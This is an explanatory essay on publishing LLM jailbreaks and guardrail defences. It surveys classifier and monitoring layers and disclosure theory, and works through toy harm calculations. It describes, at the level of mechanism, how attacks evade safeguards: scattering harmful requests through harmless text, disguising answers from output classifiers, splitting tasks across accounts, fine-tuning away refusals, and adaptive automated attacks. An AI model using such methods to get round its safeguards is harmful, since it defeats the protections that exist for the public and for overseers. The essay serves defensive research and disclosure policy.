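# Publishing attacks on and defences for language-model guardrails, and how each side adapts

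## Guardrails, jailbreaks and what can be published about them

A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure that stops a deployed language model from producing harmful output. Companies that run chatbots train their models to refuse certain requests, use other programs to check the models' inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what those guardrails should block. Many people who look for jailbreaks are trying to help. Red teaming, the authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses before adversaries do, is a routine part of releasing a model, and academics and hobbyists also look for jailbreaks independently.

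Anyone who finds a weakness in a guardrail, or builds a new guardrail, has to decide how much to publish about it. A description detailed enough for developers to check their own models may also be detailed enough for a stranger to attack one. Withholding the description is also risky, because someone else may find the same weakness independently (security researchers call this rediscovery) and use it. Computer security settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, known as the embargo. Whether that compromise suits language models depends on how far three claims hold: that disclosing specific methods lets adversaries adapt, that red teaming helps defenders keep ahead, and that one safety test before release is not enough. Judging these claims requires knowing what the guardrails are and how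 they fail.

### The layers and what each can miss

The first guardrail is refusal training, in which developers give the model examples of good refusals, or reward it for answers that people, or another model working from written principles, prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, acknowledges in its report on safeguards that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A model that refuses a blunt request may comply when the user rewords it or breaks it into steps. Anyone able to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, can remove the refusals, sometimes with a few dozen examples. If developers train the model too strongly to refuse, it starts declining ordinary medical questions, a problem known as over-refusal.

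System instructions are text that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation to set the model's task and limits. They cost almost nothing, and an operator can change them in minutes. Their weakness is that the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's message and any attached document as one stream of text, and, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains, nothing enforces a separation between them. When they conflict, the model's training determines which it follows, so an operator can't be certain that the model will obey a system instruction.

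A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The quickest way to build one is to ask an ordinary language model whether a text is harmful. The Forum notes that this becomes expensive at scale and that an attacker can get round it by splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. A classifier trained for the job takes longer to build but costs less per message, and it can cut an answer off halfway. A probe is cheaper still. It is a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while writing) instead of the text. Probes generally need retraining for every new model and may miss examples more complex than those they were trained on.

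The text a classifier is given matters as much as how the classifier was built. Anthropic's first published system, which Sharma and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the input and another for the output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported two classes of attack that defeated this design. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier never had a complete request to flag. In the other, the model disguised its answer, and the output classifier, which did not have the question, failed to flag it. Their replacement evaluates each answer together with the question that prompted it. Red teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but it is imprecise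 because it is based on only two finds.

The last layer, account monitoring, works across conversations and often after the event. Stored logs let a developer spot patterns that the real-time classifiers missed, and human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases. Review is slow, and it means that somebody reads what customers wrote. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system intended to reduce this privacy problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that customers can keep their own data and the company receives only a defined signal about the type of risk. Account monitoring does not help with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because people who run their own copy have no account for the developer to monitor.

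Developers stack these layers, an approach called defence in depth, on the theory that an attacker must get through all of them. This also makes public claims of a jailbreak hard to interpret. When a researcher posted what looked like a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the company told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only bypassed the model's own refusals, and that the separate classifiers guarding against the most serious misuse were still running. The reply was in Anthropic's interest, but the distinction is sound, because "jailbroken" can mean that one layer failed or that all of them did.

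### Kinds of attack and kinds of test

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, as the programmer Simon Willison complained in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (2024). An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or a job applicant's CV, to turn the model against its user's intent. In the direct form, the user types the overriding instruction. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training to obtain content the model should refuse, and an injection as an attack that overrides the instructions of an application or a user. The two overlap, but making a company's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the company's rules. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that protection against one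 does not ensure protection against the other, because the task an injection sets may be permissible in itself.

A public warning about an attack helps victims of indirect injection more than victims of jailbreaks. The victim of an indirect injection is the user, who can respond by keeping the model away from untrusted email. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the eventual victims can do very little with a warning.

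Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. A narrow jailbreak works on only one or a few. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on a majority of the target requests, whereas *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit tester FAR.AI, requires more than three quarters. A technique that works on 60 per cent of requests is universal only by the first definition, so the two groups' counts are not directly comparable. Attack success rates are also hard to compare, because the term may mean the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful requests on which an attack works. An attack that succeeds once in twenty attempts can still succeed on every request if the attacker retries enough.

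A static test uses a fixed set of known attacks. In the usual design, which the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) follows, testers give the model a plain harmful request, repeat the request after transforming it with a known technique, and measure how much worse the model does. Some tests also check for over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Static tests are inexpensive to run, repeatable, and allow fair comparison between models. They can become less informative over time, since a developer can train on any test set it has seen, deliberately or not. The testing company behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private for that reason.

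An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to suit the defence it faces. FAR.AI's leaderboard runs an automated toolkit of known techniques, and its makers warn that a skilled person who learned from what worked would do better. For some models, such expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A good score on a static test therefore shows that a model resists the attacks in that test, but not how well it would resist someone who keeps trying.

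### How much detail to publish

An author who has found an attack can stop at any of several points.

| What the author publishes | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|
| That the attack exists | Find it |
| Its broad class | Invent a version that works |
| Its mechanism, or why the guardrail fails | Turn an explanation into a prompt |
| A reusable template | Insert a request |
| Working prompts | Copy them |
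| Code that produces attacks | Run it, perhaps on models the author never tried |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, stayed at the top of this list when it reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Damianakis and Psounis went much further down the list for prompt injection, releasing more than 440,000 attack instructions collected from datasets that were already public. The order of the rows is only rough, because code that demands expertise and a large budget may help fewer people than a template that fits in a social media post. A working prompt can also become useless the day the developer fixes the weakness, while an explanation of why it worked stays useful for longer, both to attackers and to anyone designing the next defence.

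Proposals for grading jailbreaks already count publicity as part of the harm. On a draft severity scale from Anthropic, a technique scores highest for "discoverability" if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, proposes a similar measure and distinguishes openly published techniques from openly published prompts. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that by November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was proposing an industry-wide rating. On scales like these, publishing a jailbreak makes it more severe unless others would have found it easily anyway.

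Defences can also be disclosed at different levels of detail. The lowest level is the fact that a guardrail exists, which developers sometimes keep secret. Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards from users, then called the choice a mistake, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. The next level is the design, which Cunningham and colleagues published in some depth, including the order in which classifiers that use less and more compute examine a message. The third is the rules. Anthropic has listed the kinds of cybersecurity request that its classifiers should block and allow, in four categories from prohibited to benign, and it also publishes its system prompts. The fourth is the training data. If a developer generates that data from written rules, as Anthropic does, a detailed rulebook gives an outsider part of what they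 need to recreate it.

The most revealing thing a developer can publish about a guardrail classifier is its weights, the learned parameters that make it work. Meta and Google have done this with Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download. Releasing the weights lets a small company use a guardrail it could not have built, but it also lets attackers practise on their own copy, where no account monitoring will detect their failed attempts.

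### What it means to fix a jailbreak

A developer that receives a report tries to reproduce the jailbreak, judges how serious it is and then usually retrains a classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company retrained a classifier it wanted to loosen. Staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, took comments from experts, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. The system then diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Closing a jailbreak tightens the classifier instead. After Amazon researchers found a way round the same model's cybersecurity classifiers, the retrained version blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's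 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

SQL injection, an old attack on websites, tricks a database into running an attacker's text as a command. Programmers can patch this flaw by making the database treat whatever a visitor types as data rather than as instructions. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that such a patch may never exist for prompt injection, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no inherent division between instructions and data. Blocking known phrases also fails, because an attacker can keep rewording them.

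Jailbreaks are hard to fix completely for a related reason. A classifier learns from examples roughly where harmful requests begin, and, as CNAS observes, no model generalises perfectly from its training data. Retraining shifts the boundary to cover the reported attack, but a variant that looks different enough may still get through.

A fix that blocks a technique 99 per cent of the time still lets through about one try in a hundred. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 63 per cent after a hundred tries. Real retries are probably not independent, and Anthropic adds that what leaked in the remaining cases was too vague to help an attacker. But the calculation shows why a classifier needs account monitoring behind it, since a hundred near-identical attempts are a warning sign.

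There is disagreement about how hard such fixes are. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic retrained its classifier in about two weeks, which supports their view for the reported technique but leaves open whether it holds for the variants.

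Tightening a guardrail makes it refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin, and many jailbreaks only get requests within that margin past the classifiers. Better design can reduce the number of harmless requests refused. The 2025 system refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, while its 2026 successor flagged 0.05 per cent in a trial run.

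This procedure does not work for open-weight models. The developer can release a better version, but copies people have already downloaded stay as they are, so an embargo meant to last until the flaw is fixed would never end. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model can output less of it. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering worked on open-weight protein models but that fine-tuning might undo it.

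### From "Do Anything Now" to layered classifiers

The best-known early jailbreaks were the "Do Anything Now" prompts of 2022–23. Users shared them after the launch of ChatGPT, and researchers later studied them as they circulated. The prompts were universal, meaning that the same block of text, added to almost any request, would unlock answers about hacking, weapons or sex. Refusal training was the main safeguard against such answers.

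Developers responded by training against known attacks, paying outsiders who reported new ones, and inviting bodies such as AISI to test models before release. They also added classifiers, so an attacker had to beat several systems instead of one. Anthropic described its version in January 2025. As a result, attackers needed more time. AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and several hours for another released six months later, a roughly 40-fold rise that the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced in December 2025. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming had produced no attack that got their final system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

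The advantage did not last long. In February, AISI developed an automated attack that requires only the guarded system's responses, and according to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours that April. Protection had also become very uneven between companies. In July, FAR.AI's toolkit broke xAI's Grok 4.5 in every tested domain at a cost of $58, but found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost of up to $14,000. Days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, wrote that a universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

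## Theory of when publication helps attackers more than defenders

Attackers and defenders read the same papers on jailbreaks and guardrails. The dispute over which side gains more from publication began before chatbots, and most of the arguments come from people who look for flaws in ordinary software.

### The arguments for withholding and for publishing

The case for withholding attacks assumes that attackers learn from papers. There is some evidence for this in software, where *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) found that full disclosure of a flaw made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. The main objection is that an attack that works in a paper may not work elsewhere. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes attacks tailored to particular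 defences. Of those that beat a guarded version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, only 7 per cent also beat Meta's Llama behind the same guardrail. But the researchers replayed each attack only once, and someone who understood why an attack worked might be able to adapt it. *ADVERSA* (2026), which measured how guardrails hold up over long conversations, takes a middle course. It names the broad kinds of framing that succeeded, since earlier work had already described them, but leaves out the exact wording.

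Authors who publish attacks often reply that attackers already know the methods. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), on attacks that fine-tune a model, argues that motivated adversaries would probably find the method themselves. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the code for most jailbreak attacks is already public. The law professor Peter Swire compared this view to the efficient-markets hypothesis, on which share prices already reflect what investors know. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security writer Adam Shostack suggested that hackers have an easier task than investors, because an investor has to know more than the market, while a hacker needs only a good enough lead and can keep trying. Swire accepted in a reply on the blog that, if this is right, there is less reason to withhold information.

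The reply that attackers already know a technique doesn't account for how much they differ in ability. A government hacking team may know one that a lone teenager doesn't. The reply also weakens part of the case for publishing, because if a technique is so well known that attackers learn nothing from a paper, developers probably learn little from it either.

A stronger argument for publishing is that defenders cannot fix weaknesses they have not seen. Developers can train models on known jailbreaks, and they need realistic attacks to test new guardrails. Most public collections target undefended models, so passing a test on them shows only that a guardrail stops attacks written without knowledge of it. The usual objection is that only the developer needs to see the details, so a private report is enough. But a private report works only if someone reads it. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against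 Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that messages to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and May 2026 got no meaningful feedback. The team eventually reached an individual safety researcher there, who promised to pass the findings on. OpenAI's support staff thanked the team and forwarded the report to the responsible teams. A private report also does not help defenders at companies that never receive it.

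Another objection is that most new jailbreaks teach defenders very little. The security researcher Javier Rando argues this in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), complaining that most such papers look the same and that the field has become a contest for better scores. He advises against working on new jailbreaks without a very good reason. In a later version, ICLR Blogposts' *do not write jailbreak papers*, he records a fair criticism of that advice, which is that researchers judge their own impact poorly and tend to think their own paper is the one worth writing.

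The last argument for publishing is that secrecy hides weak defences. If a company won't describe its guardrail, customers have to take its word that the guardrail works. Swire (2001) argued in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that monopolies and government agencies tend to keep more secret than is good for society. Companies also have a commercial motive for secrecy, which Swire examined in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is hiding a design from attackers or from competitors. The objection is that openness strengthens a defence only if capable people examine it and the owner can fix the flaws they find, and that otherwise it mainly helps attackers.

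### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

These arguments conflict because each is true in some circumstances. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions under which each applies. The paper covers only deliberate misuse, not the wider benefits of open science, so a publication could help attackers more than defenders and still be worthwhile.

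On the attackers' side, the first factor is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves or hear it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count the possibility that another researcher would soon publish the same thing, because if every author reasoned that way, everything would be published. They suggest that authors instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

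The second factor is whether attackers can use the knowledge, which requires that they find it, understand it and have enough detail to act on it. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not skilled enough to have made it. How much skill they need depends on what the author releases. A new insight mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while working code also helps people with much less skill. Knowledge about defence can help attackers too, as when a detector's design shows how to avoid it.

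Shevlane and Dafoe again consider whether defenders would have learned of the problem without publication, and add how many people will work on a solution once they hear of it. Two further factors matter a great deal for guardrails: whether an adequate defence exists, and how easily it can spread to everyone who needs it.

| Factor | A published jailbreak | A published guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | Likely for a variant of a known class, less likely for a new class | Attackers can infer parts of the design by trial and error, but hardly the training data |
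| Ability to use it | Almost anyone can copy a prompt; an explanation takes skill | A design mostly helps skilled attackers; weights let them practise in private |
| Whether an adequate defence exists | Usually a partial one, since variants may survive | Outside testing may improve the guardrail, if its weaknesses are fixable |
| How far the defence spreads | A company can update a hosted model for all users at once; downloaded copies stay as they are | Other developers can adopt it, including small ones |

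The entry on rediscovery needs a qualification. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when the defender is a large technology company, it is probably better placed than anyone to make the discovery itself, so telling it is less valuable. AI companies fit that description, but they evidently miss a lot in their own searches, since AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly to warn against borrowing the habits of software security. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, and described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. OpenAI's critics drew on the same field. Two master's students replicated the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software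 flaws. The team behind Grover, a system built to generate fake news so that others could learn to detect it, justified releasing it partly by arguing that security through obscurity does not work.

These arguments suit software because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Other flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse was often more like the lock case than like a software flaw. For example, criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which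 nobody can patch. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than in software.

A jailbreak lies between the two. For a hosted model, the weakness is in a computer system that one company controls, so the worry about changing social habits matters much less, and an update reaches everyone. But the update rarely fixes the weakness completely. Open-weight models are worse than the locks in one respect, because the person holding the vulnerable copy may be the attacker, who has no reason to install a fix.

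Releasing a detector can also help attackers. The Grover paper reported that machine-written articles which got past its detector were harder to detect than the rest, unless the detector was trained on many such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe took this as a reason not to make a detector freely available, since an attacker could use it to filter their own system's output or to train that system. The same reasoning applies to releasing the weights of a guardrail classifier.

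### Kerckhoffs, Swire and what a defender can usefully hide

People who favour publishing defences often appeal to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on military ciphers. His principle is that a system should remain secure even if the enemy has a copy of it. Designers should therefore assume that their opponents know the system in detail. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* stresses that this doesn't require publishing everything or keeping everything secret. Designers may keep the system secret as an extra hurdle, so long as they don't rely on that.

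Modern encryption follows Kerckhoffs's principle by making the method public and keeping only a key secret. A key is random and easy to replace, and someone who steals one learns nothing about anyone else's. A safety classifier has no equivalent. Its weights determine what it blocks, but an attacker may not need them, because each blocked or answered request gives some information about where the boundary lies. Retraining changes the weights but may not remove the weakness. For a classifier, Kerckhoffs's principle implies that the developer should test it against people who know how it works, and should not count an attacker's ignorance as part of its strength. It does not imply that the developer has to publish the weights or training data.

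Secrecy may also be more useful to a guardrail than to a good cipher. Swire observed that designers could safely publish RSA, a widely used encryption method, because it had withstood years of expert attack. If mathematicians found a quick way to factor very large numbers, RSA would become weak and secrecy would matter again. No guardrail has a record like RSA's. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports slow progress even on toy problems, such as making a model resist tiny changes to its input. The owner of a weak guardrail therefore gains more from secrecy than the owner of a strong one, but its users would also gain more from knowing about the weakness.

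Swire's main contribution was to explain when hiding a defence works. In his example, a pit covered with leaves may well catch the first intruder, but later ones will walk round it if they saw what happened or heard about it. Hiding a defence is therefore most useful when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and cannot tell others. Attackers of computer systems can usually try many times, learn from their attempts and tell others what they learned. Swire noted that American military computers already faced over 10,000 attacks a month, and that hackers shared their successes online.

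Chatbots mostly resemble those computers, since a user can easily make many attempts and post whatever works. But Swire also distinguished the pit from a hidden camera, which an intruder may pass many times without noticing. A classifier that blocks an answer is like the pit, because the user sees the refusal. Account monitoring is more like the camera, so keeping its rules secret should protect it for longer. Banning accounts after suspicious attempts also makes it harder to keep trying, which puts the attacker closer to the position of the first intruder.

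In *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run a program as often as necessary. Swire answered that an attacker cannot do this when the program runs on somebody else's system. Today, an attacker can run an open-weight classifier as often as necessary, but the owner of a hosted one can count attempts and cut them off.

Swire's 2004 version of the model, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, weighs help to attackers against help to defenders, which gives four cases. Openness is best when disclosure helps defenders and hardly helps attackers, as advocates of open-source software assume. Secrecy is best in the reverse case, which is typical of the military. Information that helps neither side much can be public. The hard case is information that helps both sides, such as a new, unfixed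 jailbreak, which it makes sense to share only with selected defenders. Swire thought public disclosure was most useful when there are many defenders who can't be reached without also telling attackers. The many small firms that run open-weight models are harder to reach privately than a company with a hosted model.

### Rescorla's doubts about finding flaws

All of this assumes that finding flaws is worthwhile in the first place. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned that assumption for ordinary software. Imagine that a well-meaning researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher discloses it, attackers will exploit it on machines whose owners are slow to install the patch, at a cost *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If the researcher stays silent, there may be no cost at all. But with probability *p* an attacker rediscovers the flaw and exploits it privately,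 at a cost *C*<sub>priv</sub>, before it becomes public and the first cost follows as well. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost only if

*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

If private attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, for example, disclosure reduces expected harm only if the chance of rediscovery exceeds 80 per cent.

Rescorla had no direct measure of *p*, so he looked for signs that researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws. If they were, discoveries in a piece of software should become rarer as it aged. He found no significant decline in four releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. If the supply is almost inexhaustible, two people will seldom find the same flaw, and disclosing one leads to attacks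 that might otherwise never have happened. Rescorla cautioned that the data were poor and did not prove that finding flaws was useless.

The calculation treats every flaw as equally likely to turn up next, and several readers attacked that assumption. Simon (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mailing-list reply with the same title, said that in his experience the bugs he found were very much the ones that others were likely to find. In his reply to Simon (2004), Rescorla conceded that the rate of rediscovery was an open question. Simon then suggested that whether people find the same bugs depends on a critical mass of interest, in a message quoted by Wash (2004) in *Re: Is finding security holes a good idea?*

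The critics' point is probably stronger for jailbreaks than it was for software. People who attack chatbots use the same public techniques and automated tools, so they are likely to find similar jailbreaks. However, Rescorla noted in a footnote that the calculation changes if a company can fix a flaw without revealing it. He doubted that this was practical for software, because attackers may identify the flaw by studying the patch. The developer of a hosted model can retrain a classifier without releasing a patch. That strengthens the case for reporting a jailbreak privately, but not for publishing it.

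In an exchange that Rescorla (2004) quoted on the same list, Ariel Waissbein objected instead that the real benefit comes when a field learns from its mistakes and builds a theory that leads to lasting solutions. Rescorla partly allowed for this in his paper, since he limited his argument to routine flaws of known kinds and accepted that research into new classes of flaw might well be worthwhile. Rando made much the same distinction for jailbreaks two decades later.

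### A toy calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on rediscovery and repair. Suppose that harm over one year equals the number of attackers who can use a jailbreak multiplied by the number of months it works.

| Choice | Attackers | Months | Harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Private report, followed by a fix | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Silence, if rediscovery is rare | 2 | 12 | 24 |
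| Immediate publication, hosted model | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Silence, if rediscovery is common | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| Publication, open-weight copy that nobody can fix | 200 | 12 | 2,400 |

On these numbers a private report is best, and silence is better than publication only while rediscovery is rare. If a finder is unsure whether rediscovery is rare or common, and *q* is the probability that it is common, the expected harm from silence is 24 + 456*q*. This exceeds the expected harm from publication, 100, once *q* is greater than one in six.

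A private report is the best option only if the developer acts on it. Ignoring the report has the same effect as silence, so the harm rises to 24 if rediscovery is rare or 480 if it is common. A slow repair can also remove the advantage. If rediscovery is common, 40 attackers over a two-month repair give a harm of 80, slightly less than publication, but the two are equal at two and a half months, which is the argument for giving embargoes a deadline. If rediscovery is rare, the repair would have to take more than four years before publication became the better choice.

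The figure of 100 for immediate publication is optimistic, because it assumes that publicity cuts the repair time from two months to two weeks and that the fix works completely. If publicity doesn't speed up the repair, harm rises to 400. If the quick fix stops the original prompt but one reader in ten can write a variant that works, 20 attackers continue for another eleven and a half months and add 230 to the original 100.

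For the open-weight copy, no plausible change to the inputs makes publication better than silence. The two would be equal only if all 200 attackers were going to find the jailbreak anyway. The calculation leaves out the harm that a published attack prevents by helping people build better guardrails for later models, and including it could change the ranking. For the hosted model, that benefit would have to exceed 96 to make immediate publication better than a private report. An author could often get much of the benefit with less harm by publishing after the fix. The calculation also treats all attackers as equally dangerous, although two experts may do more damage than a hundred people copying a prompt.

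### Whether a complete defence is possible

In both the toy calculation and Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends heavily on whether an adequate fix exists. Two theoretical papers give reasons to doubt that a filter around a model can ever be complete.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters that judge text by its meaning. Their first argument concerns requests for computer programs. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing, implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour falls into a forbidden category. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but detecting malicious software is difficult in practice too.

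Their second result does not assume unlimited memory. If a model can disguise its answers in any reversible way that a user requests, a filter that checks only the answer cannot determine what the text will mean to that user. To guarantee that no harmful answer gets through, it would have to block every answer. This assumes that the model follows such instructions reliably, which models in 2023 often did not. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result does not cover a filter that checks the question as well as the answer, which is the design Anthropic later adopted. Their third problem would remain, because a person may assemble something harmful from separate answers that are each harmless. That person has to know how the pieces fit together, and so may need little help.

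Developers want a filter to use much less computing power than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that no such filter can work for some models. The proof relies on a standard assumption from cryptography, that some puzzles are quick to set but take a known minimum time to solve. A harmful request can look exactly like an innocent one to any program that lacks the time to solve the puzzle, while the slower, more powerful model can solve it and respond. A related theorem about filters on the model's output holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model.

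Ball and colleagues prove their theorem for a model they constructed for the purpose, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. But they say cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while it is running. It therefore does not cover probes, which do have that access, but this does not show that probes are reliable.

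Both papers show that certain kinds of filter cannot be perfect, but neither implies that attackers and defenders must keep outdoing each other forever. The results leave open how often an ordinary attacker could find a gap in a real system, and how much effort or money that would take. Glukhov and colleagues describe a way around the limits of filters, which is to let the model return only answers approved in advance, although that would remove most of the model's usefulness. They mainly recommend treating misuse as a security problem and relying more on controlling access and monitoring users. Even without a perfect filter, developers can still deter attacks in practice by making them too slow, expensive or conspicuous to be worth attempting.

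## What followed the publication of software flaws and jailbreak prompts

The toy calculation above used invented numbers. Researchers have measured some of these quantities for ordinary software, because antivirus programs and network monitors record attacks as they happen. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is the AI companies' own logs, which outsiders cannot search, so most public evidence about jailbreaks in use comes from online forums and interviews.

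### Attacks on software before and after disclosure

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that nobody has yet disclosed publicly. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched for such attacks in data from 11 million computers running products from Symantec, the antivirus company where they both worked. For each flaw that had since become public, they identified the malicious files that exploited it and checked when those files first appeared in the computers' download records. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and one lasted 30 months.

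After disclosure, attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The number of different malicious files exploiting them rose at least 183-fold, probably because criminals were copying attacks that had already worked into other malicious software. Criminals also quickly attacked flaws that had not been zero-days. Of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that were later attacked, 42 per cent were attacked within 30 days. Attacks could continue for years. When the study ended, 58 per cent of the antivirus signatures linked to the 18 zero-days were still detecting attacks.

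The largest increases are probably exaggerated. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards, which are not equivalent measures. Their method also misses files that change form with each copy, so it may have undercounted the early attacks. A flaw may also become public because somebody notices attacks on it, and growing attacks are easier to notice. These problems could easily explain a doubling, but hardly a rise of several orders of magnitude.

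The results also give mixed support to Rescorla's argument that staying silent about a flaw may do no harm. In these 18 cases attackers already knew about the flaw, so silence would have left them able to keep using it. But 15 of the 18 attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure, which fits Rescorla's view that private attacks do less harm than public ones. The number of computers is an imperfect measure of harm because attackers mostly use zero-days against chosen targets, which may be unusually valuable.

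Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured the effect of publication with honeypots. These are computers that nobody uses for legitimate work, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. The researchers recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some flaws were secret at the time, some were public but had no patch, and the rest had patches.

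On average, secret flaws attracted 0.55 attacks per computer per day, and published flaws without a patch attracted 0.45. That comparison is misleading because the two groups contained different flaws, and attackers may have preferred some to others. Arora and colleagues therefore measured how attacks on published flaws changed from one period to the next and subtracted the change for secret flaws. By this method, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day.

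That figure appears to contain a sign error. The paper's table shows attacks on published flaws falling from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting only the sign reduces the average effect to about 0.25. A separate regression, which adjusted for lasting differences between flaws, gave 0.11. All three estimates are positive, but they are imprecise because attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws.

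The honeypots also recorded attacks on 28 per cent of the secret flaws, which suggests that attackers often rediscover flaws before they become public. The percentage is probably too high for flaws in general, because the sample came from a database of flaws that had all become public by the time the researchers drew it. It therefore excluded any flaw that only one person ever found and kept secret. The sample was also small, with never more than 38 secret flaws at a time.

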